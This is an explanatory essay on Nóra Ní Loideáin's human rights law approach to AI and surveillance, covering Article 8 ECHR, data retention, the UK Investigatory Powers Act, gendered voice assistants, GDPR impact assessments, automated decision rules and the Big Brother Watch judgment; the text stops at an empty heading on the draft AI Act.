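# Nóra Ní Loideáin's human rights law approach to governing artificial intelligence

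## Her starting point: European privacy law and state surveillance, to 2018

Nóra Ní Loideáin is a legal scholar who works on privacy, data protection and state surveillance. She directs the Information Law and Policy Centre at the University of London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies. The centre announced that she would take up the post in May 2017. Before that she clerked for the Irish Supreme Court, worked as a legal and policy officer for Ireland's Director of Public Prosecutions, and took a doctorate at Cambridge. Her University of London staff page, *Dr Nóra Ní Loideáin*, lists her as joint editor-in-chief of *International Data Privacy Law*, an Oxford University Press journal, since 2024. An older profile, the Information Law & Policy Centre's *Dr Nóra Ni Loideain*, records that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, appointed her to its Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group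 in 2019. The Home Office, whose surveillance bill she had criticised in 2015, reappointed her in 2026. The group is now called the Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee, a broader name that the Home Office attributed to the group's growing role in advising on AI and machine learning. The committee's *Membership* page lists her among its 15 members.

She tests technologies against rights that European and international law already protect, and calls for clear legislation where that law leaves the limits vague. She has applied this method to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, to a virtual assistant called Nadia for users of Australia's disability insurance agency, and to facial recognition and other biometric systems in policing. The university's list of her publications, which runs to September 2025, includes no title about general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.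 Her centre's conference that November was about regulating AI, and the draft programme, the Information Law & Policy Centre's *ILPC Annual Conference 2025* (2025), listed her as opening it, but the annual lecture was on biometrics and policing. Applying her reasoning to chatbots therefore requires extrapolation.

### What Article 8 requires of a state

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) is a treaty that binds 46 states, including the UK. Article 8 protects the right to respect for private life. People who believe a state has breached this right can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) once they have tried the national courts.

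Article 8 places a negative duty on states, including their police forces, ministries and intelligence agencies, not to interfere arbitrarily with private life. Ní Loideáin notes in *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2024) that the Strasbourg Court regards this as the "essential object" of the article. States also have a positive duty to protect people against private actors. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a company had monitored an engineer's messages and dismissed him for using a work account for private chats. The Court ruled against Romania because the Romanian courts had not properly weighed the engineer's privacy against his employer's interests. It could not rule against the company, which is not a party to the treaty.

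For AI, much depends on which duty applies. When police point a face-matching camera at a street, the state is acting and has to justify what it does. If the complaint is about a company's voice assistant, the claimant has to show that the state did too little about it. That is usually harder, because governments have some latitude in how they protect people.

When the state itself is the one intruding, the Strasbourg Court's traditional test runs in this order:

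1. The Court establishes whether there is an interference. The threshold is low. Authorities interfere when they merely store data relating to someone's private life, whether or not anyone looks at it afterwards, and even public information counts once they collect and store it systematically.
2. The interference must be "in accordance with the law" (the legality condition). It needs a basis in domestic law, which can be a statute or court judgments. That law must also be accessible and foreseeable, meaning that people can find it and can work out from it when the authorities may act.
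3. The interference must pursue one of the legitimate aims in Article 8, such as preventing crime or protecting national security. The aims are broad, and states seldom lose on this point.
4. The interference must be "necessary in a democratic society" (the proportionality condition). The state has to show a pressing social need and go no further than that need requires. "Necessary" is a stricter word here than "reasonable" or "desirable".

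If a measure fails the legality condition, the Court traditionally does not consider proportionality. So the quality of the written law can decide a case without the Court weighing how useful the surveillance is.

Foreseeability is especially hard to apply to secret surveillance, since the police cannot warn a suspect that they are about to tap his phone. The Court accepts that people need not be told when they will be under surveillance, but it requires the law to limit officials' discretion. A power without limits is contrary to the rule of law, however sensibly officials use it. The Court used this principle to develop six minimum safeguards that a law on secret surveillance should contain. The table below applies them to an invented Telephone Interception Act.

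| Safeguard | What the invented Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The nature of the offences | Police may tap a line to investigate "any harmful activity" | Fails |
| The categories of people | Police may tap "any person of interest" | Fails |
| A limit on duration | Three months, with one renewal | Meets |
| Procedures for examining, using and storing the data | Named officers listen, keep a log and store recordings on a secure system | Meets |
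| Precautions when sharing the data | Only prosecutors may receive recordings, on written conditions | Meets |
| When to erase or destroy the data | Police destroy recordings within 30 days of a case closing | Meets |

The four provisions that pass limit how long a tap may last and control what happens to the recordings, but none limits whose calls the police may record, or why. A tenant who complains to a newspaper about her landlord could be a "person of interest" engaged in "harmful activity", and she could not rule this out by reading the Act. The Act would therefore fail the legality condition, even if the police had so far used it only against kidnappers.

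French law once had both of these gaps, along with several others. In *Kruslin v France* (1990), which Privacy International's *Human Rights Issues with the draft Communications Data Bill* (2017) discusses, the Strasbourg Court objected that the law did not define whose telephones the authorities could tap or for which offences. The applicant, whom the police had recorded during a murder inquiry, won even though investigating a murder was a serious enough aim.

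The Court sets less strict requirements for measures it considers less intrusive than interception, and does not always require all six safeguards. People can therefore disagree about which requirements should apply to a new technology.

### The EU Charter and the two data protection laws

EU law also protects private life, through the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (the Charter), which does so much as Article 8 does and has a separate right to the protection of personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg (the Court of Justice) interprets the Charter. *Legal Constraints*, a chapter on the law governing surveillance, describes the ECHR as "a floor for interpreting the EU Charter rights, but not a ceiling". This is because Article 52(3) of the Charter gives Charter rights the same meaning and scope as the ECHR rights they correspond to, but allows EU law to give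 more extensive protection.

The Charter binds EU institutions, and it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, whereas the ECHR covers everything a state does within its jurisdiction. The Charter stopped being part of UK law after Brexit, but the ECHR still binds the UK, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires British public authorities to comply with it.

In 2016 the EU adopted two data protection laws together, both ranking below the Charter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most handling of personal data by companies and public bodies, and applies directly in every member state. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police, prosecutors and other authorities when they handle data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Directives take effect through national legislation, in this case Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 in the UK. The GDPR applies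 if a supermarket runs face-matching software to spot shoplifters, but the law enforcement rules apply if the police compare the same footage with their custody photographs.

The two laws also set different rules. A company may process personal data based on a customer's consent or its own legitimate interests, while the police may do so only when it is necessary for a task set out in law. The police may use biometric data to identify someone only when strictly necessary. They can also withhold information from the person concerned more readily than a company can, to avoid tipping off a suspect. Neither law covers national security.

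### The Data Retention Directive

Ní Loideáin's doctoral research was about an EU law that failed these standards, the Data Retention Directive. The EU adopted it in 2006, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London. It required member states to make phone and internet companies keep their customers' metadata for up to two years, so that national authorities could use it against serious crime. Metadata includes who contacted whom, when, for how long, from where and on what device, but not the content of the communication.

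In *EU Law and Mass Internet Metadata Surveillance in the Post-Snowden Era* (2015), Ní Loideáin disputed governments' claim that keeping metadata was a minimal intrusion. She cited the case of Malte Spitz, a German Green politician who asked his mobile phone provider for his own records. The provider had recorded his location and phone use more than 35,000 times over six months, enough to reconstruct his movements in detail. She also argued that the Strasbourg Court had treated any processing of metadata as an interference since *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984).

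That is a generous reading of *Malone*. The judges accepted that a phone company may log the numbers a customer dials to bill him, but objected to the release of the log to the police without the customer's consent. Later judgments support her better because they treat storage by the authorities as an interference in itself. She criticised the Strasbourg Court for applying its safeguards less strictly to metadata than to phone tapping.

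She was equally critical of the evidence for the directive. Companies had previously kept such data for about six months on average, for billing. No EU institution offered empirical evidence for extending this to as long as two years, and the European Commission had recommended a one-year limit in its own preparatory report because it thought keeping data longer would add little for the police. Courts in Bulgaria, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Germany and Romania had already struck down national laws that implemented the directive.

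National courts cannot declare EU legislation invalid, so the Irish High Court and the Austrian Constitutional Court referred the question of the directive's validity to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. More than 11,000 people had joined the Austrian challenge. On 8 April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid from the day it was made. The judges accepted that metadata was valuable to investigators. But they found that the directive covered practically the whole European population "without any differentiation, limitation or exception". It allowed access without prior approval by a judge or another independent body, set no objective criteria for the retention period, and did not properly secure the data or guarantee its destruction.

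The court treated retention of the data as an interference in itself, separate from any later access by the police. IViR, the University of Amsterdam's institute for information law, has published an abstract with the same reading of the judgment, that merely collecting metadata interferes with privacy.

Several of the faults correspond to the Strasbourg safeguards on the people covered, duration, access and destruction. The Court of Justice counted them against the directive's proportionality, whereas the Strasbourg court would traditionally count such gaps against legality. Ní Loideáin's early work draws on both courts, and the difference matters little for her purposes because a law that lets officials set their own limits is likely to fail in either court.

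Two of her other claims about the judgment look weaker now. She argued that Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance by US intelligence had emboldened the judges. Her main evidence, which is suggestive at most, was that they objected, without being asked to, that the directive did not require companies to keep the data inside the EU. She also argued that storage within the EU had become part of the right to data protection generally. *An Unstoppable Force and an Immoveable Object*, an editorial she co-wrote in 2018, still counted it among the new requirements for data that states process for law enforcement and security. However, the GDPR allows companies to send personal data abroad under certain conditions, so no general rule of that kind has followed.

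### The Investigatory Powers Bill

In November 2015 Theresa May, then Home Secretary, published a draft Investigatory Powers Bill to replace the UK's scattered surveillance laws. Parliament published written evidence on the bill from Cambridge's Technology and Democracy Project in December 2015 and April 2016. Ní Loideáin's profile lists this evidence among her submissions. Before Parliament published it, she had set out her own view in an openDemocracy article, *The UK Investigatory Powers Bill*.

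She first credited the bill with gathering powers from several Acts into one text that Parliament could examine, which serves the purpose of the legality condition, and with barring local authorities from accessing people's browsing histories. However, on the same day as the bill, the government published "handling arrangements" showing that the intelligence agencies were already acquiring communications data and personal datasets in bulk, under rules that Parliament had never openly scrutinised. She argued that publishing those rules did not remedy the earlier secrecy, because Article 8 requires the law to be clear when the authorities use the power.

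Her longest objection was to a requirement that internet companies keep, for 12 months, records of the websites each customer visited. The Home Secretary likened these records to an itemised phone bill. Ní Loideáin replied that a year of records could reveal a person's religion, politics, health or sex life. The proposed law nonetheless gave 46 public authorities access to communications data, for purposes that included assessing tax and protecting public health.

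The government's case for 12 months relied mainly on two studies. One examined 6,025 referrals from an American child-protection centre over nine months, and the other examined the devices of about 600 suspects in serious crime investigations. Both concerned serious crime, so neither could justify access for tax collection. May cited *Digital Rights Ireland* when asked in Parliament for her evidence, but in that judgment the Court of Justice had only required objective criteria for whatever period a legislature chose, and had not endorsed a particular one.

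Ní Loideáin also objected to how officials would get access to the data. A senior official at the authority requesting the records could approve the request, and in a small authority, that official could even be working on the same investigation. She proposed that the bill's new judicial commissioners decide in those cases.

Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016 and kept the 12-month limit. In 2018, the campaign group Liberty challenged the retention rules in the High Court, which held them incompatible with EU law because they did not limit access to serious crime or require prior review by a court or an independent body. The government then moved most approvals to an office under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a change that went further than Ní Loideáin had proposed. Her position on mass retention itself was less successful, as the High Court did not accept that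 the Act allowed general and indiscriminate retention.

### From phone records to the smart city

In her 2017 article on Cape Town, Ní Loideáin applied the same questions outside Europe, and to the city's use of "smart city" technologies against crime rather than to telephones. According to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Cape Town as a Smart and Safe City*, she examined the municipal authorities' main initiatives and their compliance with the right to data privacy under international human rights law, South Africa's constitution and its data protection statute. The ECHR does not apply there, but the constitution imposes a similar test. The state may limit a right only through a law of general application, and only so far as is reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society. South Africa passed its data protection statute in 2013, but the main provisions did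 not take effect until 2020, so they were not yet in force when the city was building its systems in 2017.

Two ideas from these years recur in her work on AI. She treats collecting data as an interference with privacy in itself, so an authority cannot defend a system by saying that it discards most of the data or that nobody looks at it. She also treats broad official discretion as a legal defect, even without proof that anyone has abused it. Both ideas suit automated surveillance, which covers many people the police do not suspect of anything and whose misuse outsiders can rarely prove.

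The argument from discretion has a limit, already visible in 2015, because a government can answer it by setting the power out in law. The Investigatory Powers Act is long, detailed and public, and it authorises a great deal of surveillance. Against a law like that, Ní Loideáin had to rely on proportionality, where judges give much more weight to the state's claims about what the police need.

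## Discrimination by design and automated decisions, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Ní Loideáin turned from state surveillance to consumer products. She and Rachel Adams, then an early career researcher at Ní Loideáin's centre, argued that Apple, Amazon and Microsoft discriminated against women by giving their voice assistants, Siri, Alexa and Cortana, a female character. They first argued this in "Gendered AI and the Role of Data Protection Law", an October 2018 essay for the blog Talking Humanities, and followed it with two journal articles. According to the abstracts on the University of London list of her publications, the December 2019 article relies on international women's rights law and the April 2020 article on EU data protection law.

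### From a female voice to indirect discrimination

In the essay, Ní Loideáin and Adams pointed to the assistants' voices, names and scripted replies. The companies said they chose the names because software recognises them easily, but Ní Loideáin and Adams argued that the names also fit sexualised ideas about women. Siri is a Nordic name meaning "beautiful woman who leads you to victory", and Cortana was originally a character in the Halo video games with a transparent, unclothed digital body.

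The best evidence they offer is the voice assistants' replies, because people had to write them. When a user called Siri a bitch, it replied "I'd blush if I could". Alexa answered the same insult with "Well thanks for the feedback". Microsoft scripted Cortana to say "I'm female. But I'm not a woman" when users asked whether it was a woman.

Ní Loideáin and Adams's legal argument was that giving a woman's voice to assistants that must obey repeats the stereotype of women as servants. They argued that people who give these assistants orders every day will come to see real women differently, which puts women as a group at a disadvantage. They therefore called the design choice a form of indirect discrimination.

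The label of indirect discrimination does not fit perfectly. The EU directive on equal treatment at work, which the barrister Kelly-Lyth reproduces in her training slides, defines indirect discrimination as an "apparently neutral" practice that would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has an objective justification. Ní Loideáin and Adams described the choice of a female voice as "far from a neutral practice", which sounds more like direct discrimination. But Alexa gives men and women the same service, and direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another. The more charitable reading is that the practice looks neutral, since the companies explain it by citing clarity and users' preferences, and only its effects fall on women.

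### Women's rights law and the companies

The 2019 article relies on the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women (CEDAW), a UN treaty of 1979. Article 5 obliges states to take "all appropriate measures" to change social and cultural patterns that rest on stereotyped roles for men and women (quoted in Völkerrechtsblog). According to the International Commission of Jurists (2026), the treaty's expert committee holds that states must not discriminate themselves, must exercise due diligence to prevent discrimination by others, and must work towards equality in practice. Ní Loideáin and Adams's argument depends on the duty of due diligence, which resembles the positive duty under Article 8 of the ECHR and requires a state to deal with a company whose product spreads a harmful stereotype.

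It is hard to find a state that will regulate the assistants. The United States, home to all three companies, signed CEDAW in 1980 but never ratified it. The UK and the EU's member states did ratify it, and could regulate the assistants sold there. If they do nothing, the CEDAW committee can criticise them, but it cannot fine governments or companies such as Amazon.

For companies, the article uses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, companies should check whether their products harm people's rights, prevent the harm where they can and remedy it where they have caused it. By this standard, Apple should have looked into the effects of Siri's character before launch, although nobody can sue it for ignoring the Principles.

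Ní Loideáin and Adams conceded this in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on privacy and private companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (2019), in *The Right to Privacy (Article 8) and the Digital Revolution*, quoted them as saying that the Principles "are not binding on state parties or private companies" and that few had put them into practice. The committee nonetheless thought the Principles would address many of its concerns if companies fully implemented them, and it asked the government to consider making internet companies follow them. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that will require some of the largest companies to carry out human rights checks, but those duties do not apply yet.

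International law on stereotypes has also developed slightly. The CEDAW Committee's draft *CEDAW General Recommendation No. 41 on Dismantling Gender Stereotypes* (2026), dated 4 March, interprets Article 5 of the convention and has a part on non-state actors. The consultation closed on 12 May, according to For Women Scotland's *CEDAW on gender stereotypes* (2026). A final text could strengthen the argument that states must act, although the committee's general recommendations are guidance and do not bind states as the treaty does.

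Because the companies are American, Ní Loideáin and Adams (2019) also examined, in *Female Servitude by Default and Social Harm*, whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat a feminised assistant as an unfair commercial practice. The FTC can at least act against the companies directly. But under US law, a practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A change in social attitudes is hard to present as an injury to consumers, and a customer who can switch to a male voice can avoid the injury.

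### An impact assessment for a voice assistant

EU law offered a more practical route. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex. In the 2018 essay, Ní Loideáin and Adams argued that the Charter's right to data protection also serves other rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The GDPR's data protection impact assessment could then supply the procedure.

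Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out an assessment before starting any processing likely to create a high risk to the "rights and freedoms of natural persons". A company that places microphones in millions of homes would struggle to argue that it is exempt. The 2020 article's abstract calls for assessments that go beyond privacy and make companies address the social impact of their products. The table shows what this could mean for an invented voice assistant.

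| Step | Questions about privacy | What the wider reading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the processing | What does the device record, and where do the recordings go? | What name, default voice and scripted replies does the user hear? |
| Judge necessity and proportionality | Does the company need to keep recordings after it has answered? | Does the assistant need a female default to work? |
| Assess the risks | Could the device record a private conversation by accident? | Could users and bystanders, including children, learn to associate women with obedience? |
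| Choose measures | Delete recordings early and fit a microphone switch | Ask each user to pick a voice and rewrite the replies to insults |

If a high risk remains after the last step, the company must consult the data protection regulator before it goes ahead.

The wording of Article 35 partly supports the wider reading. Its opening paragraph refers to "natural persons", which could include a woman who has never owned a voice assistant. Ní Loideáin and Adams rely on this breadth because they count harm to third parties and society. But the paragraph listing what an assessment must contain refers to risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the company handles. EU regulators said in 2017 that the rights in question are mainly privacy and data protection but may include freedom from discrimination.

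These assessments appear to be narrower in practice. A German practitioner who regularly carries them out for voice assistants published a guide on JD Supra. Its listed contents cover patents, business models, language processing, security and privacy law, but not discrimination.

### Does the argument hold?

The GDPR applies only to the processing of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, using or sharing information about an identifiable person. Amazon's designers did not process their customers' data when they chose Alexa's voice. A lift that announces each floor in a recorded female voice may reinforce the same stereotype, but the GDPR does not apply to it. The GDPR covers Alexa because it records people, whatever the gender of its voice.

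This objection is stronger against a duty to change the voice than against a duty to consider it. A company that already has to assess its recordings must consider people's rights and freedoms, and it can hardly describe the product without mentioning how it talks. But if the company finds a stereotype during the assessment, that finding does not make the stereotype unlawful.

A second difficulty is that no individual woman can show how Siri has harmed her. But EU equality law does not always require a victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice found direct discrimination although no rejected applicant had come forward. The definition of indirect discrimination also covers a practice that "would put" people at a disadvantage, so the disadvantage need not have happened yet.

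Even so, *Feryn* was about access to jobs, and the director's words would obviously deter applicants. A game that offers no female characters falls between *Feryn* and Alexa. In Cloisters' *Algorithms, Apps & Artificial Intelligence*, barristers warn that app makers could face indirect discrimination claims for neglecting part of their customer base. They cite research from 2015 in which fewer than half of the top "endless runner" games with gendered characters offered a female one. A woman who buys such a game can say she got a worse product than a man did, whereas Alexa disadvantages women only through other people's attitudes. The EU's directive on equal treatment in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising, which suggests that legislators did not want equality law to police stereotypes in general.

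The evidence that attitudes change is also thin. In January 2026, Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, collected figures on abuse. In one experiment from 2023, 18% of users' interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male one and 2% for a robot without a gender. Brazil's Bradesco bank counted 95,000 sexually harassing messages to its feminised chatbot in a year. These figures show that people treat machines worse when they seem female, but not that the same people go on to treat women worse, which Vijeyarasa presents as a risk.

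Vijeyarasa also found that newer law does not fill the gap. Most assistants fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, which carries most of the Act's duties, and gender stereotyping does not meet the threshold for a ban. Canada requires gender-based assessments for government systems, but not for private companies. She wants legislation to treat gendered harm as high-risk and to make such assessments compulsory, with penalties. Ní Loideáin and Adams hoped to get something close to this from the GDPR, and Vijeyarasa's call for a new law suggests that the GDPR has not delivered it.

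The companies have since changed some of the designs. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, reports that Siri's reply to the insult became "I don't know how to respond to that", and that Microsoft discontinued Cortana. In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and began asking users to choose. Gendered Innovations attributes the new replies to public scrutiny, which included the work of Ní Loideáin and Adams, but notes that the assistants still deflect abuse without objecting to it. Apple's change helps the legal argument in one respect, because a company that claims a female default is necessary now has to explain why Apple manages without one.

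In their 2018 essay, Ní Loideáin and Adams warned that if data protection law takes on too many interests, the fight against discrimination could be overlooked. Experience with sex discrimination, they wrote, shows that equality requires specific policies against the structural causes of discrimination. They therefore wanted impact assessments to be only one part of a wider, evidence-based policy. Calvi (2022) noticed a similar overreach in work on smart cities, where people increasingly present the same assessments as an answer to "countless fundamental rights challenges".

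### Su's doubts about human rights law

In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (2022), Anna Su, a law professor in Toronto, accepts much of the case for Ní Loideáin's method. "Fairness" has at least 21 definitions in computer science, whereas courts and campaigners have narrowed the meaning of equality through decades of argument. Human rights law also gives countries a common standard. Unlike a company's ethics code, it comes with institutions that can investigate.

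Her first doubt is about enforcement, because outside Europe's regional system international bodies can do little more than shame a violator, and a lawsuit helps only where the courts work. She also doubts that human rights law can change the structures behind a problem, because it tends to focus on individuals whose rights someone has infringed. Ní Loideáin and Adams avoid that mistake, since their complaint is about women as a group, but a group harm without a claimant is the hardest kind to prove in court.

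Su's third doubt, about cooptation, weakens the 2020 article the most. Companies can turn impact assessments into box-ticking and then produce the paperwork when someone complains. She gives the example of Nevsun, a Canadian mining company whose auditor reported in 2015 that the risk of child labour at its Eritrean mine was "remote". Five years later, Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue the company. Facebook also commissioned an assessment of its role in Myanmar, where UN investigators had said it helped stir up hatred of the Rohingya. Two researchers later found that the assessment had not adequately examined the most serious effects. The GDPR makes this behaviour easy because companies write their own assessments and do not have to publish them. A voice assistant's maker could therefore record the stereotype as a low risk without anyone outside the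 company reading the reasons.

Su gives an example of human rights law addressing more than harm to individuals, and she does not conclude that it is useless for AI. In 2021 Canadian privacy authorities ruled against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, for subjecting Canadians to mass surveillance. The ruling fits Ní Loideáin's general preference for legislation better than it fits the Guiding Principles, because the authorities were applying binding privacy statutes enforced by regulators.

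### "Nadia" and connected devices

Some of these objections do not apply to the paper on "Nadia" that Ní Loideáin presented with Adams and Damian Clifford in 2021. According to the abstract, the Australian disability insurance agency's assistant had a female persona, used AI designed to provoke emotions, and monitored sensitive health and biometric data from people considered vulnerable under international law. Processing personal data was central to this case, and a public agency was responsible. A disabled person who needs the agency's support also cannot avoid its assistant as easily as someone who dislikes Alexa can avoid Alexa.

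The paper uses the human rights frameworks of the EU and the ECHR to assess which safeguards the agency should have had, although neither framework binds Australia.

Her 2019 article on the "internet of things", meaning everyday objects that collect and share data, is more conventional. She describes a future in which nothing controls what devices share, with whom or why, and calls the GDPR a "port in the data-sharing storm". The same year, Melanie Smallman, a lecturer at University College London, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that her gym's machines sent her data to an app she had never signed up for. She spent two days trying to find out where the data went, repeatedly asked for the sharing to stop, and gave up. The committee concluded that the GDPR's protections looked adequate on paper but that companies were not complying. The UK regulator had a budget of just over £40 million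 in 2018, while Google's UK revenue was £1.4 billion.

### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Alexa's choice of a reply is not a decision of this kind, so the rule does not address stereotypes. Organisations may make the decisions Article 22 covers only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. With a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score itself counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

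Ní Loideáin has written less about this rule than about surveillance or stereotypes. The Joint Committee's 2019 report quotes her and Adams on the Guiding Principles, but not on automated decisions. The closest statement is in the 2018 essay, which names AI-driven profiling as a threat to the right to non-discrimination. The committee went further than Article 22 and recommended that nobody should make important decisions, such as refusing someone a service, based on inferences from people's data.

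The UK, by contrast, has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. According to the law firm JMW's *Automated Decision Making and Data Protection*, the Act largely removes the prohibition but keeps it for significant decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Suppose a lender's software rejects an applicant because of her income and repayment history. Under the old rule, the lender needed one of the three exceptions. It can now rely on its own legitimate interests, provided it tells her about the decision and lets her contest it before a human. If the software also uses her medical records, the stricter rule still applies.

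While the Act was still a bill, Open Rights Group (2024), a digital rights organisation, objected to it in a joint letter. The letter cited the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in 2020 and the Dutch courts' rulings against Uber's automated dismissals, and said that people would no longer be able to challenge a case like the A-level results under the new rules. That overstates the change, because the right to contest a decision survives. In most cases, though, people can no longer argue that the organisation should not have automated the decision at all, so it is up to them to notice a mistake and complain.

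These rules do not apply to a decision if a human had "meaningful" involvement in it. The Act also lets ministers define that phrase by regulations, as the Conservative peer Lord Holmes pointed out, so whether the law protects someone may depend on the government of the day. Ní Loideáin's earlier work gives reason to distrust this power.

That definition matters because many systems leave a human formally in charge. *Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026), a report for London's local authorities, stresses that the UK GDPR covers only a subset of automated decisions. If a council officer properly reviews each recommendation to refuse a benefit, the safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply, even if the officer nearly always agrees with the software. Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity, asked Parliament to extend the safeguards to systems that play a significant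 role in a decision a human then reviews, but the 2025 Act did not do so.

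## The European courts and the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Ní Loideáin's work on surveillance relies on courts to hold governments to fixed safeguards. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights loosened the safeguards it requires in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, and she criticised the judgment within days. That August she tested the draft EU AI Act against the stricter case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union.

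### Bulk interception

Campaign groups and journalists brought the case after Edward Snowden's disclosures, challenging surveillance under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Parliament had replaced most of that Act by the time of the judgment.

Bulk interception, unlike a phone tap, does not start with a suspect. Ní Loideáin (2021) explained to digital rights campaigners in *Bulk Surveillance* how it worked in Britain. The intelligence agencies tapped some of the roughly 100,000 "bearers" that carry internet traffic and filtered the traffic for communications of possible intelligence value. They searched the results with methods that included machine learning, and analysts then examined a selection. People whose messages the agencies collected would almost never find out.

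The case reached the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the Court's most important cases. It held that Article 8 does not prohibit bulk interception for national security and that states have wide latitude in deciding whether they need it. But the six safeguards came from cases about tapping particular people's phones. The Court said that two of them, on offences and categories of people, did not readily fit bulk interception, in which an agency searches a cable for unknown plots and cannot list its suspects in advance.

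The Court therefore adopted eight criteria for bulk interception. It asks whether the law clearly defines:

1. the grounds for authorising interception
2. when an individual's communications may be intercepted
3. how officials obtain authorisation
4. how they select, examine and use the material
5. what precautions they take when sharing it
6. how long they may intercept, and when they must erase what they store
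7. how an independent authority supervises them
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards.

The new list is longer, but the Court uses it differently. It makes a "global assessment" of the whole system, which also considers how the system works in practice and any evidence of abuse. A law with no rule on erasing data would fail if each safeguard were a minimum requirement, but in a global assessment the government can argue that strong supervision makes up for the gap.

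In the Information Law & Policy Centre's *Not So Grand*, Ní Loideáin argued that this reduced the safeguards to "no more than best practice". In 2016 the same Court had said that modern surveillance required better safeguards, and she found the reversal hard to believe. She also pointed out that the judges had relied on details in the British government's submissions when they accepted its limits on storing data. This is a strong point, because what a government tells a court years later can't help anyone foresee how officials will use a power.

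### Merging legality with proportionality

The Grand Chamber examined the legality and proportionality conditions together, as the Court had done in several earlier surveillance cases. In *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Ní Loideáin argues that this joint analysis makes the Court's reasoning "ad hoc, patchy" and less detailed about what states must do.

The hypothetical Telephone Interception Act would fail the traditional test for its vague wording alone. Under a joint test, the government could cite the kidnappers whom the police caught by using the Act, and the vague wording would be one factor among several.

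A claimant can still win on necessity alone, as the protester in *Catt v United Kingdom* (2019) did when the Court skipped the legality condition. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the Court's first judgment on police facial recognition, Moscow police had used the technology to identify and find a man who had protested peacefully and alone. The judges strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, but they ruled in his favour because using the technology against him was not necessary in a democratic society. Other governments learned from the judgment that they need detailed rules on facial recognition, but they learned little about what those rules should contain.

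Ní Loideáin also criticises the Court for requiring fewer safeguards for less intrusive measures, a practice she calls the "hierarchy of intrusiveness". In *Breyer v Germany* (2020), for example, the Court approved a law requiring phone companies to record the identity of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card, because it considered the intrusion fairly limited.

Some ranking is reasonable, since a list of subscribers does not need the same rules as a wiretap. But ranking gives governments a reason to describe new technology as a mild version of something old. If judges compare a face-matching camera with ordinary CCTV, they will accept a vaguer law than if they compare it with a DNA database.

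### What the Court did require

The Grand Chamber nevertheless found unanimously that the UK's bulk interception regime had breached Article 8. A minister had authorised the interception, when a body independent of the executive should have done so. Warrant applications did not have to specify the categories of search terms, and nobody had to approve in advance the terms linked to particular people. The Court also found breaches in the rules on obtaining data from phone and internet companies, and in the protection of journalists' material. It found none in the arrangements for receiving intelligence from the United States.

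The first judgment in the case, by a smaller panel in 2018, had called judicial authorisation "highly desirable" but not essential. The Grand Chamber was stricter in one respect. It still did not require a judge, but it made independent authorisation at the outset a "fundamental" safeguard. Ní Loideáin's statement that no minimum standards remain is therefore too strong. On the same day, the Court also ruled against Sweden, whose system a smaller panel had approved in 2018.

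She also overstated how much the Court had changed what counts as an interference with private life. She objected that the Court no longer treated access to intercepted data as a separate interference, but it applied Article 8 at every stage and treated the intrusion as more serious once an analyst examines the material. The Court moved closer to her position on metadata. It was not persuaded that collecting metadata in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, and it applied the same safeguards to both.

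Her view that the judgment cast doubt on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is debatable. Under that Act, a minister issues a bulk warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it, the so-called "double lock". She did not accept this as independent authorisation, but the commissioners have held high judicial office, and a bulk interception warrant cannot take effect without their approval. Their method of review is easier to object to, because they apply judicial review principles rather than taking the decision afresh.

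Monika Zalnieriute, who later co-edited the book containing Ní Loideáin's facial recognition chapter, made a different criticism in *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (Verfassungsblog, 2021). She objected that the Court had focused on procedure and accepted mass surveillance itself. Only one of the 17 judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, rejected bulk interception in principle. Restoring the six safeguards as a minimum would not fully answer her objection, since a state could meet all of them and still intercept millions of people's messages.

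### The draft AI Act and police biometrics

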